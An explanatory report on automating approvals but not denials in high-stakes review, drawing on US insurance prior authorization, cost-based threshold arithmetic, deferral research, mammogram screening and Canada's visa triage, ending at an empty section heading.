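# Automating approvals but not denials: asymmetric use of AI in high-stakes human review

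## How a review works when only approvals are automated

In asymmetric automation, software may approve a request on its own, but only a person may deny one. The design suits organisations that receive more requests than their staff can read closely and that expect to grant most of them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets software approve eligibility in routine visitor cases, and its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The design does not depend on recent AI, since health insurers have used decision trees to generate approvals for some time, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by the health-policy research organisation KFF.

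Much of the public evidence on this design comes from prior authorization in American health insurance, under which a treatment is covered only if the insurer approves it beforehand. Concurrent review takes place during care, and claims review takes place afterward, when the insurer decides whether and how much to pay. Any of these is usually called utilization review when the decision depends on whether the treatment is medically necessary.

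Insurers mostly require prior authorization for expensive care such as hospital stays, skilled nursing and chemotherapy. Medicare Advantage is the private version of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Its insurers received nearly 53 million requests in 2024, about 1.7 per enrollee, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The insurers' trade group, AHIP, defends prior authorization as a check on care that departs from clinical guidelines. One example in its *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025) is a patient with abdominal pain whom the insurer directs to an ultrasound instead of a CT scan, avoiding the CT scan's cost and radiation.

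### One request, from intake to appeal

Suppose a physician asks an insurer to cover fourteen sessions of physical therapy. The physician's office sends the request with supporting records, quite possibly by fax. In AHIP's October 2024 survey of its members, 45% of requests for medical services arrived by phone, fax or post. The insurer usually cannot open the patient's chart. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) explains that the insurer works from what the office sent, often a summary prepared by non-clinical staff. A request with a missing page can therefore look much like one from a patient who does not qualify. If waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life or health, the request goes onto an expedited track with a shorter deadline.

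Software then compares the records with the insurer's written criteria for the treatment. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the developer's own paper, describes a system that combines explicit rule structures with large language models and can only approve a request or escalate it to a human. Simpler systems run through a list of yes-or-no rules. Others use a model to estimate the probability that a request contains grounds for denial, and software approves every request whose estimate falls below a threshold set by the insurer.

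If the therapy request passes, it goes through the approval channel, where software approves cases without full human review, and the physician's office may have an answer within minutes. If it does not pass, the software defers it to a person, and it joins the residual queue, which holds everything the software did not approve. A deferred request has not been denied. At Surescripts, an electronic prescribing company that automates approvals without AI, a request that the system cannot verify is marked as having insufficient evidence and then goes through whatever process the physician's office used before. The company puts its automatic approval rate at 34%, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported.

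A reviewer now reads the file. In the Anterior paper, the reviewers were registered nurses, and they too could only approve a case or escalate it, so the asymmetry can extend to the first human reviewers. A reviewer with the power to deny can cover all fourteen therapy sessions, some of them, or none. KFF counts approval of ten out of fourteen sessions as a partial denial. Partial denials made up 27% of the 4.1 million denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024.

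The insurer sends notice of its decision, and the patient or physician can appeal a denial, but few do. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of denials were appealed in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found no such automatic step in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people with low incomes) or on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where individuals buy their own cover.

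### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

An insurer makes a wrongful denial when it refuses a request it should have approved, and a wrongful approval when it approves one it should have refused. Here "positive" means "grounds for denial found", just as a medical test is positive when it finds disease. A wrongful denial is therefore a false positive, and a wrongful approval is a false negative. Readers who treat approval as the positive result will read every error rate backwards. A deferral is neither kind of error. If the software fails to approve a good request and a person then approves it, the final decision is right but takes longer.

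Individual cases show the harm a wrongful denial can do. Amy Smith, a teacher with a rare bile duct cancer, told reporters that a liver transplant was her only chance of a cure. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several times to cover it, then approved it after she got help with her appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The insurer did not answer questions about her case.

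How often this happens is much harder to establish. Analysts usually rely on the share of appeals that succeed. That can overstate the frequency, because a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document, or understate it, because nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials are never appealed. The share also depends on the appeals system. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed standard denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the ACA Marketplace. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage plans are more careful when reviewing their own denials because an independent reviewer will see any they uphold.

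Sources differ even on the basic denial rate. AHIP's members reported that they ultimately approve about 98% of requests for medical services in Medicare Advantage, while the federal data that KFF used show that 7.7% of requests were denied in 2024. Successful appeals explain only a small part of the gap. About 11.5% of denials are appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeed, so appeals reverse about 9% of denials, which would lower the rate from 7.7% to roughly 7%. Physicians' offices resubmitting requests with the missing paperwork may explain some of the remaining difference. AHIP's figure also depends on what 21 plans chose to report.

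### Four ways to divide the work

Two things separate the common arrangements: who makes each kind of decision, and what the human reviewer sees while making it.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Who denies | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions both ways | Software | Software | No reviewer before the decision |
| Recommendation with sign-off | A person | A person | The file and the model's recommendation to approve or deny |
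| Automatic approval, output shown | Software in clear cases, a person in the rest | A person | The file and the model's score, flags or summary |
| Automatic approval, output withheld | Software in clear cases, a person in the rest | A person | The file, without some or all of the model's output |

Fully automatic denial does occur, and it doesn't require sophisticated technology. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of using an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity for each claim. The settlement set up a fund to compensate enrollees.

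Adding a human signature helps less if the human tends to follow the machine. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "toothless human-in-the-loop" for reviews that satisfy a legal requirement without being thorough. They warn that an AI-generated summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers may press reviewers to stick closely to the model's recommendations. The concern about summaries also applies to automatic approval with output shown, since a reviewer can still read a model's summary of the file before the file itself.

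Mello and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the more complex ones without an AI-curated summary or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time.

Insurers' promises are vaguer and fit more than one row of the table. AHIP's 2025 text limits AI to quicker approvals, "not for denials based on medical necessity without a clinician review". Read literally, the final phrase allows a model to propose a denial if a clinician reviews it, which is recommendation with sign-off. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a set of slides that the insurers showed to state regulators, has the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", but the text below it does not mention AI. The commitment is that a qualified clinician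 will review every denial based on medical necessity, with no detail about what the clinician sees on the screen.

A survey by state regulators suggests that insurers use AI, or are considering it, far more often for approvals than for denials. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 companies. For individual plans, 52 named approval of prior authorization requests as a use of AI and 9 named denial. The counts were 47 and 7 for small-group plans, and 45 and 5 for large-group plans. They appear to include companies that were only planning or exploring such a use, so they reflect intentions at least as much as practice. Although some companies named denial, every plan that responded to AHIP's survey said that it does not use AI to deny on clinical grounds without a clinician's review. Both results can be true if a clinician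 signs the denials that a model proposes.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 requests a day. Under its coverage rules, 900 deserve approval and 100 do not. Software approves 600, all correctly, and people review the other 400.

The 400 requests in the residual queue must include all 100 that deserve denial, along with 300 that deserve approval. The share that deserves denial therefore rises from 10% at intake to 25% in the queue. Three of every four requests in the queue should still be approved, so a reviewer who held a request's presence there against the patient would be wrong most of the time.

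The share of requests approved automatically varies widely in practice. AHIP's members said in 2024 that they approved about 20% of prior authorizations for medical services in real time, and the participating plans have promised that at least 80% of approvals will be made in real time by 2027. The invented insurer, with 600 automatic approvals out of a possible 900, would fall short of that target. The Mississippi Division of Medicaid (2026) counted about 1.09 million pharmacy authorizations in 2025. Its claims system generated 87.69% of them automatically, with no request from the provider, because the patient already met the criteria. Outside that automatic route, the agency recorded 60,322 approvals and 73,421 denials. Its overall denial rate was 6.76%, but more than half of what the system did not approve automatically ended in denial. The share of denials in the remaining queue depends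 on how much the software has already approved, so the invented insurer's 25% is only one possibility.

### The case for the design

Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, and much of the work is routine checking of records against coverage rules. If software approves the easy requests at once, patients wait less and reviewers have more time for the hard ones. When the software approves a request by mistake, the insurer pays for a treatment it didn't have to cover, but a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. The design therefore speeds up approvals, where mistakes do less harm, and leaves possible denials to human judgment. It also protects some patients from reviewers' mistakes. At the invented insurer, 600 patients a day get approval without the risk that a reviewer will wrongly turn them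 down. These benefits are inferred from the design, and Mello and colleagues caution that evidence on how widely insurers use these tools, and how well they work, remains scarce.

The reasoning also assumes that a wrongful approval does much less harm than a wrongful denial. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on overtreatment, which costs up to $100 billion a year by an estimate in the Los Angeles Times. Some wrongful approvals harm the patient as well as the payer, as in AHIP's example of needless radiation from a CT scan. Wrongly approving an operation may do more harm than wrongly approving one therapy session.

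Whether the model is really absent from denials is disputed. AHIP says that AI does not deny care without a clinician, but *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, responds that mounting evidence shows otherwise. Part of the dispute is about what it means for AI to deny care, since a model that never issues a denial can still write the summary on which a clinician bases one.

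Finally, people have to handle the rest in time. The invented insurer's staff still have to review the 400 files a day that the software could not clear. The National Health Law Program cites a former Cigna medical director who said that she and other doctors were pressured to rush claim reviews without fully examining patients' records. The median response time, which KFF found was about one day for standard requests in 2025, is a poor measure of delays in human review. At the invented insurer, software answers 600 of 1,000 requests at once, so the median wait is close to zero however long the other 400 patients wait.

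## Setting thresholds when the two errors have different costs

The hypothetical insurer's software approved 600 requests a day and left 400 to people. A lower approval threshold would have left more to people. The choice of threshold depends on the costs of a review, a wrongful approval and a wrongful denial.

Let *p* be the probability that a case contains grounds for denial. Assume for the moment that the software estimates *p* correctly and that human reviewers never make mistakes. Each way of handling the case then has an expected cost:

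- Automatic approval costs *p* × the cost of a wrongful approval, because it goes wrong only when grounds for denial exist.
- Automatic denial costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrongful denial, because it goes wrong only when they don't.
- Human review costs the price of the review, whatever *p* is.

The organisation should choose whichever of automatic approval, automatic denial and human review has the lowest expected cost. If *p* is the probability that a case should be denied, automatic approval has a lower expected cost than review when *p* is below the cost of review divided by the cost of a wrongful approval. Automatic denial has a lower expected cost than review when 1 − *p* is below the cost of review divided by the cost of a wrongful denial.

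In this invented example, a review costs 50, a wrongful approval costs 1,000 and a wrongful denial costs 20,000, including the harm to the applicant.

- Approve automatically if 1,000*p* < 50, which means *p* < 5%.
- Deny automatically if 20,000(1 − *p*) < 50, which means 1 − *p* < 0.25%, or *p* > 99.75%.
- Send everything in between to a person.

At the 99.75% threshold, review and automatic denial cost the same. If 400 cases each have a 99.75% chance of being correctly denied, reviewing them all costs 20,000. Denying them all without review wrongs one applicant on average, which also costs 20,000.

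An organisation with no reviewers can only approve or deny, and at these costs it should deny when the probability that denial is correct exceeds 95.2% (20,000 divided by 21,000). Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the general form of this two-way rule in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*. With reviewers, the threshold for automatic denial is higher because the organisation can pay 50 to find out the right decision instead of guessing.

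If reviewers are perfect, the approval threshold does not depend on the cost of a wrongful denial, because neither automatic approval nor a perfect reviewer ever turns down a valid case. The software should approve below 5% whether that cost is 20,000 or 20 million. The usual argument for the design, that wrongful denials do much more harm than wrongful approvals, therefore justifies extra automatic approvals only if reviewers are fallible.

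### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers wrongly deny 2% of valid cases and miss the problem in 10% of invalid ones. A valid case sent to review now carries an expected harm of 2% × 20,000 = 400, and an invalid one carries 10% × 1,000 = 100. Adding the fee gives the full cost of a review:

50 + 400(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 450 − 300*p*

The two comparisons become:

- Approve automatically if 1,000*p* < 450 − 300*p*, so 1,300*p* < 450, so *p* < 34.6%.
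- Deny automatically if 20,000(1 − *p*) < 450 − 300*p*, so 19,550 < 19,700*p*, so *p* > 99.2%.

Accounting for reviewer error raises the approval threshold from 5% to about 35%. For a case with *p* = 20%, automatic approval costs 200 on average. Review by a perfect reviewer would cost 50, so the case would go to review. Review by a fallible reviewer costs 390 on average, more than automatic approval, and 320 of that comes from the chance of denying a qualified applicant.

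Nearly all of the change in the approval threshold comes from reviewers' wrongful denials. The threshold would be 32.1% if reviewers' only error were denying valid cases, and 5.6% if their only error were approving invalid ones. Cutting the wrongful denial rate from 2% to 0.5% lowers the threshold to 15%, so an organisation that has never measured this rate cannot reliably set its threshold. Reviewers may also approve an almost certainly invalid case by mistake, which lowers the denial threshold by about half a percentage point.

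Only 10% of the invented insurer's requests deserve denial, so software that could not tell one request from another would give each a *p* of 10%. With these numbers, the rule would then approve all 1,000 unread. Even in the residual queue, where 25% deserve denial, approving every case would cost less (250 per case) than reviewing it (375). Review is worth paying for only if the software can pick out the cases with a high *p*. This could be a reason to review much less, but the arithmetic omits how physicians would respond. If they learned that every request was approved, they would send different requests, and *p* would no longer be 10%.

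The arithmetic also assumes reviewers are equally reliable on every file and at every hour. Reviewers probably do better on obvious cases, which would pull the thresholds back somewhat. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most deferral methods for assuming constant human performance. Its own method assumes accuracy rises while an expert warms up and falls as the workload builds up. If tired reviewers wrongly deny more often, the error costs above would justify a higher approval threshold late in a shift.

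### Chow's rule and its descendants

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an item. The literature calls this the "reject option", where "reject" means declining to classify a case, not refusing the applicant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should answer "yes" when the probability is above 1 − *c*, "no" when it is below *c*, and decline in between. With *c* = 0.2, the cut-offs are 80% and 20%. Dividing the review cost by two different error costs changes these symmetric cut-offs to 5% and 99.75%.

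Software can follow the rule without knowing the exact probability if it can tell which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, but even that can be difficult. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for each class.

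Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty whenever the software declines a case, and it doesn't account for who decides the case next. Later work, known as learning to defer, assumes the case goes to a person who can also be wrong. In the simplest version, where all mistakes count equally and there is no penalty for using the person's time, the software should defer when the person is more likely than the software to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives that rule.

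*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed why whether to automate should be decided case by case, using retinal photographs that doctors check for diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%, but splitting the photographs between them brought the error down to roughly 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the images where the algorithm was weak, and part from having more doctors read each image that wasn't left to the algorithm.

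Raghu and colleagues also asked what happens when an algorithm's mistake counts as worse than a doctor's. They could identify a group of images, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no mistakes, and a separate model trained to predict errors enlarged the group to 44%. Even a very high penalty would not rule out automating these images, because there were no errors to penalize. That is encouraging for an approval channel, although an algorithm that made no errors on these images in the evaluation set may still make one on the next patient.

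### Cost-aware deferral on a river

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang tested a rule very close to the one above. They used a classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. They assigned illustrative costs of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, the software should act on a "safe" prediction only if the chance of error is below 1%, but it can act on a "warm" prediction with a chance of error up to 33%.

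One study compared Chow's rule, which uses the classifier's own confidence, with a second model that used six kinds of warning signal to predict when the classifier would be wrong. The second model was slightly better at ranking days by risk, but its cost was higher, at 0.567 per day against 0.416. It did worse because the 1% cut-off required it to estimate very small risks from 1,195 training examples, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. An organisation that buys a more elaborate risk model for its approval channel may also find that it does worse than a rule based on the classifier's own confidence.

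The result reversed when the classifier was badly calibrated. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, Chow's rule had a cost of 1.478 and the second model 0.566. Across 13 ordinary classifiers, the second model did better on six. Most of its advantage seems to have come from correcting the probabilities, since a simpler recalibration did about as well.

Yu and colleagues also let the simulated reviewers make mistakes. The classifier alone was right on 92.7% of all days and on about 93% of the days it referred to a reviewer. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time therefore lowered the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. With 70% accurate reviewers, a rule that accounted for their low accuracy referred fewer days and cut the cost from 1.994 to 1.563. A fully automatic rule tuned to the same costs had a cost of 0.596. The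 simulated reviewers' mistakes did not depend on how hard the day was, so real reviewers could compare better or worse with the classifier.

The classifier was then applied to ten other river stations without retraining, and its error rate there ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Chow's rule still sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review, because the classifier's confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. A separate check, which tests only whether the new data resemble the training data, sent every day at every station to human review. Assuming perfect and unlimited review, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. An approval channel can face a similar shift when there is a new treatment, a new visa category or a changed application form, and the software's own confidence gives little warning of it.

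### Budgets for wrongful approvals

Instead of weighing the costs of the two errors for each case, an organisation can set a budget, such as "no more than 5% of what the software approves should have been refused". The budget limits the average error rate across the software's approvals, while the cost threshold limits the risk of each approved case. If the probabilities are well calibrated, approving only cases with less than a 5% chance of warranting refusal also keeps the average below 5%.

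In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested how often that works with real scores. System One models are fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The tasks included allowing or blocking a message and keeping or discarding a document. No human was available, so the software took the cautious action in any uncertain case. The budget limited the share of harmful items among those the software let through, which corresponds to the share of automatic approvals that are wrongful.

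They compared three ways of choosing the threshold, over six datasets and budgets from 5% to 50%:

| Method | Times over budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the score: set the threshold equal to the budget | 105 of 250 | 42.0% |
| Choose the threshold that looked best on a sample of labelled cases | 108 of 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test: accept a threshold only if the sample gives statistical evidence that it meets the budget | 12 of 153 | 7.8% |

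The second method went over budget more often, but usually by a small amount. Trusting the score produced the severe overshoots, the worst of which was 73 percentage points above a 5% budget. One model's average calibration error was 3.4 points on a moderation dataset and 29 points on scientific papers, so a vendor's general claim that its probabilities are calibrated is weak evidence that they will be calibrated for a particular use. Trusting the score could also be needlessly strict. On one dataset with a 15% budget, it let through 68.7% of harmless messages, while Learn Then Test let through 96.8% and stayed within budget.

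Learn Then Test is reliable partly because it sometimes returns no threshold. At the 5% budget, it returned one for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. Its guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test sample, an assumption that failed on the rivers. Roughly half the items in these datasets were harmful or otherwise "positive", far more than the share of visa or insurance requests that deserve refusal, so the failure rates would not carry over directly to those requests.

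*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which studies how many expert evaluations are needed before software may release answers unreviewed, finds that a rule whose error rate is well below the permitted limit is easier to certify than one that barely meets it. An organisation can therefore make certification easier by setting a stricter threshold.

### A very high bar is still not a ban

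The analysis so far does not rule out automatic denial. Under the assumed costs, automatic denial costs less than human review when the probability that a case is invalid exceeds 99.75%, or 99.2% if reviewers are fallible. For a case that is certainly invalid, this holds however high the finite cost of a wrongful denial, so a ban on automatic denial needs further premises.

**The software's probabilities are least trustworthy in the range where it would deny cases.** Suppose it is overconfident by two percentage points at both ends. If it gives a case a 4% chance of warranting denial, the real chance is 6%, so approving the case has an expected cost of 60, compared with 50 for a perfect review. If it gives a case a 99.8% chance, the real chance is 97.8%, so denying the case has an expected cost of 440 instead of 40. Compared with review, the same two-point error loses 10 on the approval and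 390 on the denial.

Checking the denial side is also harder. If an organisation accepts a 10% risk of certifying a bad threshold, the formula in Messoudi and Mansar requires at least 45 sample cases without a single error to certify a 5% error rate, and 920 to certify 0.25%. The organisation also needs correct answers to compare against, and ordinary reviewers can't supply them. If reviewers approve 10% of invalid cases, flawless software would appear to be wrong in 10% of its denials.

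This is a good argument against automatic denial on matters of judgment, such as whether a treatment is medically necessary. It is weaker when the ground for denial is a plain fact, such as an expired policy. A large insurer could also collect 920 carefully checked cases. The premise therefore supports ruling out automatic denial until someone has shown it works, but not ruling it out permanently.

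**The applicant has a right to be heard.** The software estimates *p* from the file, and even a well-calibrated estimate can't account for what was on a missing page or what else the applicant knows. Many people would add that someone facing a refusal deserves a chance to answer even if the answer changes nothing. But a hearing does not require a human to make every denial. Software could notify the applicant of an intended refusal and pass the case to a person if the applicant replied. The right to be heard therefore rules out automatic denials without warning, but it supports a complete ban on automatic denials only if silence often means the applicant was ill, confused or never saw the letter. That is plausible for benefits claimants and less so for large companies.

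Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that no established framework settles who is accountable when medical AI acting autonomously makes a mistake. Some blame the manufacturer and others the hospital. This problem applies to both automatic approvals and automatic denials, so it can't by itself justify treating them differently. But the losses fall on different people. An insurer whose software wrongly approves a treatment loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault. When the software wrongly denies a treatment, most of the loss falls on the patient. Having a named reviewer may help, but only if that person has read the file. Making the insurer pay for wrongful denials would address the problem more directly.

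**Most denials are never appealed**, so most wrongful ones stay in place and the organisation never finds out about them. This keeps the cost of a wrongful denial high. If every wrongly refused applicant appealed quickly and won, a wrongful denial would only be a delay. If that cut its cost from 20,000 to 2,000, the threshold with a perfect reviewer would drop from 99.75% to 97.5%. The lack of appeals affects software and human decisions alike, because applicants who don't appeal a machine's refusal mostly don't appeal a reviewer's either. The two differ only when a fault in the software repeats the same wrongful denial across thousands of similar files.

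None of these premises justifies a ban alone, though the calibration argument contributes the most. A ban can also be justified because automatic denial saves so little. With a perfect reviewer, it saves at most the 50 that the review would have cost, and only when the case is certain to be invalid. With the fallible reviewers above, it saves at most 150. Very few cases will exceed the threshold for automatic denial anyway. An organisation that is even slightly unsure of its software therefore gives up little by having people make every denial, as long as it has enough reviewers.

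### Whose costs go into the sum

The results in these examples depend mostly on the loss assigned to a wrongful denial, which no dataset provides. Babii and colleagues note that such losses usually come from the decision-maker's objectives or a cost-benefit analysis, and are not estimated along with the probabilities. Losses can also vary by case. If a wrongful approval costs 10,000 for an operation and 1,000 for therapy, the perfect-reviewer threshold is 0.5% for the operation and 5% for the therapy.

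An insurer and a patient will assign very different costs to the same wrongful denial. The patient may go without treatment, while the insurer may face an occasional appeal and some bad publicity but saves money on treatment. Suppose the insurer counts only its own costs and arrives at 500 instead of 20,000, with everything else unchanged.

| Price of a wrongful denial | Reviewers | Approve automatically below | Deny automatically above |
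|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (patient's harm included) | Perfect | 5% | 99.75% |
| 20,000 (patient's harm included) | Fallible | 34.6% | 99.2% |
| 500 (insurer's costs only) | Perfect | 5% | 90% |
| 500 (insurer's costs only) | Fallible | 6.6% | 74.6% |

In the last row, the software would refuse a patient with a 25% chance of qualifying. The model and reviewers are the same as in the second row, and only the price has changed. Patients' own weighing of the costs would be no better guide. They don't pay for the review and pay little of the cost of a wrongful approval, so most would want everything approved except treatments that might harm them.

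Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain the gap with an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others has interests of their own. They argue that organisations making important decisions about people act, to varying degrees, for the public, and that the balance between their two kinds of error can reveal whose interests the system serves. (They call a decision "positive" when it favours the applicant, so their false negatives are wrongful denials.)

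The public wants some imbalance between the two errors. Criminal courts accept acquitting guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Cofone and Strandburg think that denying food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to one that doesn't, so a system that can't avoid mistakes should lean towards wrongful approvals. But an agency may lean towards wrongful denials for bad reasons. Its overseers may notice wrongful approvals more easily, or it may have to pay for each approval while others get the benefit. An organisation that fears complaints may instead approve too much.

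They propose requiring organisations to publish their error rates and justify any marked imbalance. Their argument is legal, and they do not measure how often organisations skew their systems. For asymmetric automation, the argument implies that a promise never to deny by software is not enough to show good faith. An insurer could keep that promise, set its approval threshold near zero and leave everything else to reviewers who deny too readily. Publishing error rates for the whole process, including the reviewers' decisions, would expose this.

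### When the reassuring answer is the dangerous one

The outcome people hope for is often not the safer one to get wrong, though everything above assumes it is. Cofone and Strandburg mention software that screens families for child abuse. Parents welcome a finding of no abuse, but if it is wrong, a child stays in danger.

Medical screening has the same structure. Software that clears scans as normal resembles an approval channel because it gives patients good news and saves radiologists the reading, but here "positive" means disease, and the software's error is a missed disease. Under the same formula, the software should clear a scan automatically when the probability of disease is below the cost of a reading divided by the cost of missing the disease. If a reading costs 50 and a missed cancer costs 100,000, the threshold is 0.05%, a hundred times stricter than the 5% for approving an insurance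 request.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 screening mammograms from one American site to simulate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the low-risk ones. The researchers scored each mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates risk. Radiologists had already read them all, and 864 of the women (0.76%) had breast cancer within a year.

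| | Clear scores up to 0.05 | Clear scores up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall for more tests | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The higher threshold comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that gives equal weight to the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women cleared. The paper calls it mathematically optimal, but the formula doesn't account for how harmful a missed cancer is. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one saves 44,093 more readings but misses 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught. Few people would knowingly accept one more missed cancer for about every 400 readings saved and 30 unnecessary recalls avoided.

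The lower threshold looks safer mainly because of the assumption that radiologists with fewer images to read would catch some cancers they would otherwise have missed. Catching 30% of those would make up for the 30 lost cancers, but the 30% is hypothetical and the true figure is unknown.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, applied two strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every scan. In the second, AI declared low-risk scans normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on Cancer.fr. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it also found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women. The extra cancers came from the scans that radiologists still read, with AI support, because automatic clearing by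 itself can only miss cancers. The trial therefore supports the combined system more than it supports leaving scans unread.

A strict threshold also limits how much work the software can remove. Nash and colleagues cite studies of chest X-rays in which software caught more than 99% of abnormal scans but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones, leaving the rest for radiologists. They want radiologists to re-read a random sample of the cleared scans, since otherwise nobody would notice abnormal scans the software had missed. Clearing scans by software alone is still theoretical in the UK, where the law requires a human to sign every report, including those for normal scans. Insurers, by contrast, are promising to automate approvals, the favourable outcome in their field.

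## How automatic approval is built and checked

After setting an approval threshold, an organisation still has to choose which decision to give the software, keep unsuitable cases away from it and find its mistakes. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has published a good deal about how it does this. Federal rules require it to publish assessments of its automated tools, and according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, it has published more of them than any other federal department or agency. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the department that runs the tools.

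### Choosing the decision

The department started with visitor visas. Officers judge each applicant's eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility means meeting the requirements of the programme, which for a visitor includes satisfying the officer that they will leave on time. Admissibility covers security, crime, health, finances and misrepresentation. The department let software approve eligibility and left admissibility to officers.

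*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) uses interviews with government staff to explain why Canada chose visitor visa applications from China and India for machine-learning triage. Many visitor applications were simple, their number was growing, and the stakes seemed lower than for permanent residence. Online applications from China and India also provided plenty of structured data, and the two countries accounted for 51.74% of visitor visa applications in 2018. Nalbandian approached 198 people and 89% declined, so the explanation is based on roughly 22 interviews.

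She objects that the stakes are not low for someone who needs a visa to see a dying relative. But the harm to that person comes from a refusal, which the software can't issue. The more relevant risk for an approval channel is that Canada admits someone it should have turned away, and a visitor visa limits that harm because it expires.

Deciding eligibility takes some judgment. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for two work permit tools, IRCC answered "yes" when asked whether the system would make assessments that require judgment or discretion. The department could still automate part of that judgment by approving only the applications on which it expected officers to agree.

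### Writing and learning the rules

The visitor visa system has two layers of rules. The first went live in April 2018 for online applications from China, according to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. Experienced officers wrote its rules to pick out applications that show signs of criminality or a security threat, or that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. These applications skip the second layer and go straight to an officer.

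The work permit tools also send applications with known admissibility concerns to officers. Excluding these cases from automatic approval first is safer than having a model weigh the adverse information along with everything else, because in a model that adds up points, a good travel history might outweigh a criminal record.

The second layer uses machine learning. Nalbandian reports that the department's data team built hundreds of models before choosing one, and trained them on applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017, excluding incomplete or low-quality files. IRCC says the general method is to scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. Making that estimate would normally require refused applications too, so Nalbandian's description of the training data may be incomplete.

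The team also considered "black-box" models, whose reasoning people can't follow. Nalbandian was told that these performed only slightly better than readable if-then rules, so the department chose the rules. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use, and the software can't add or change any by itself. This helps explain why IRCC says in the minister's briefing that it does not use "intelligent automation", meaning AI that learns and makes decisions, but also describes analytics models that approve eligibility automatically. Machine learning finds the rules, and the software applies a fixed set that people have approved.

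Before launch, the National Research Council of Canada called the method "excellent". Nalbandian recommends an outside review, noting that the council is itself a government body. A Director General, a senior official, also approved the officer rules. This official became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued, and is accountable for thousands of decisions without having read the files.

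### What the officer still checks

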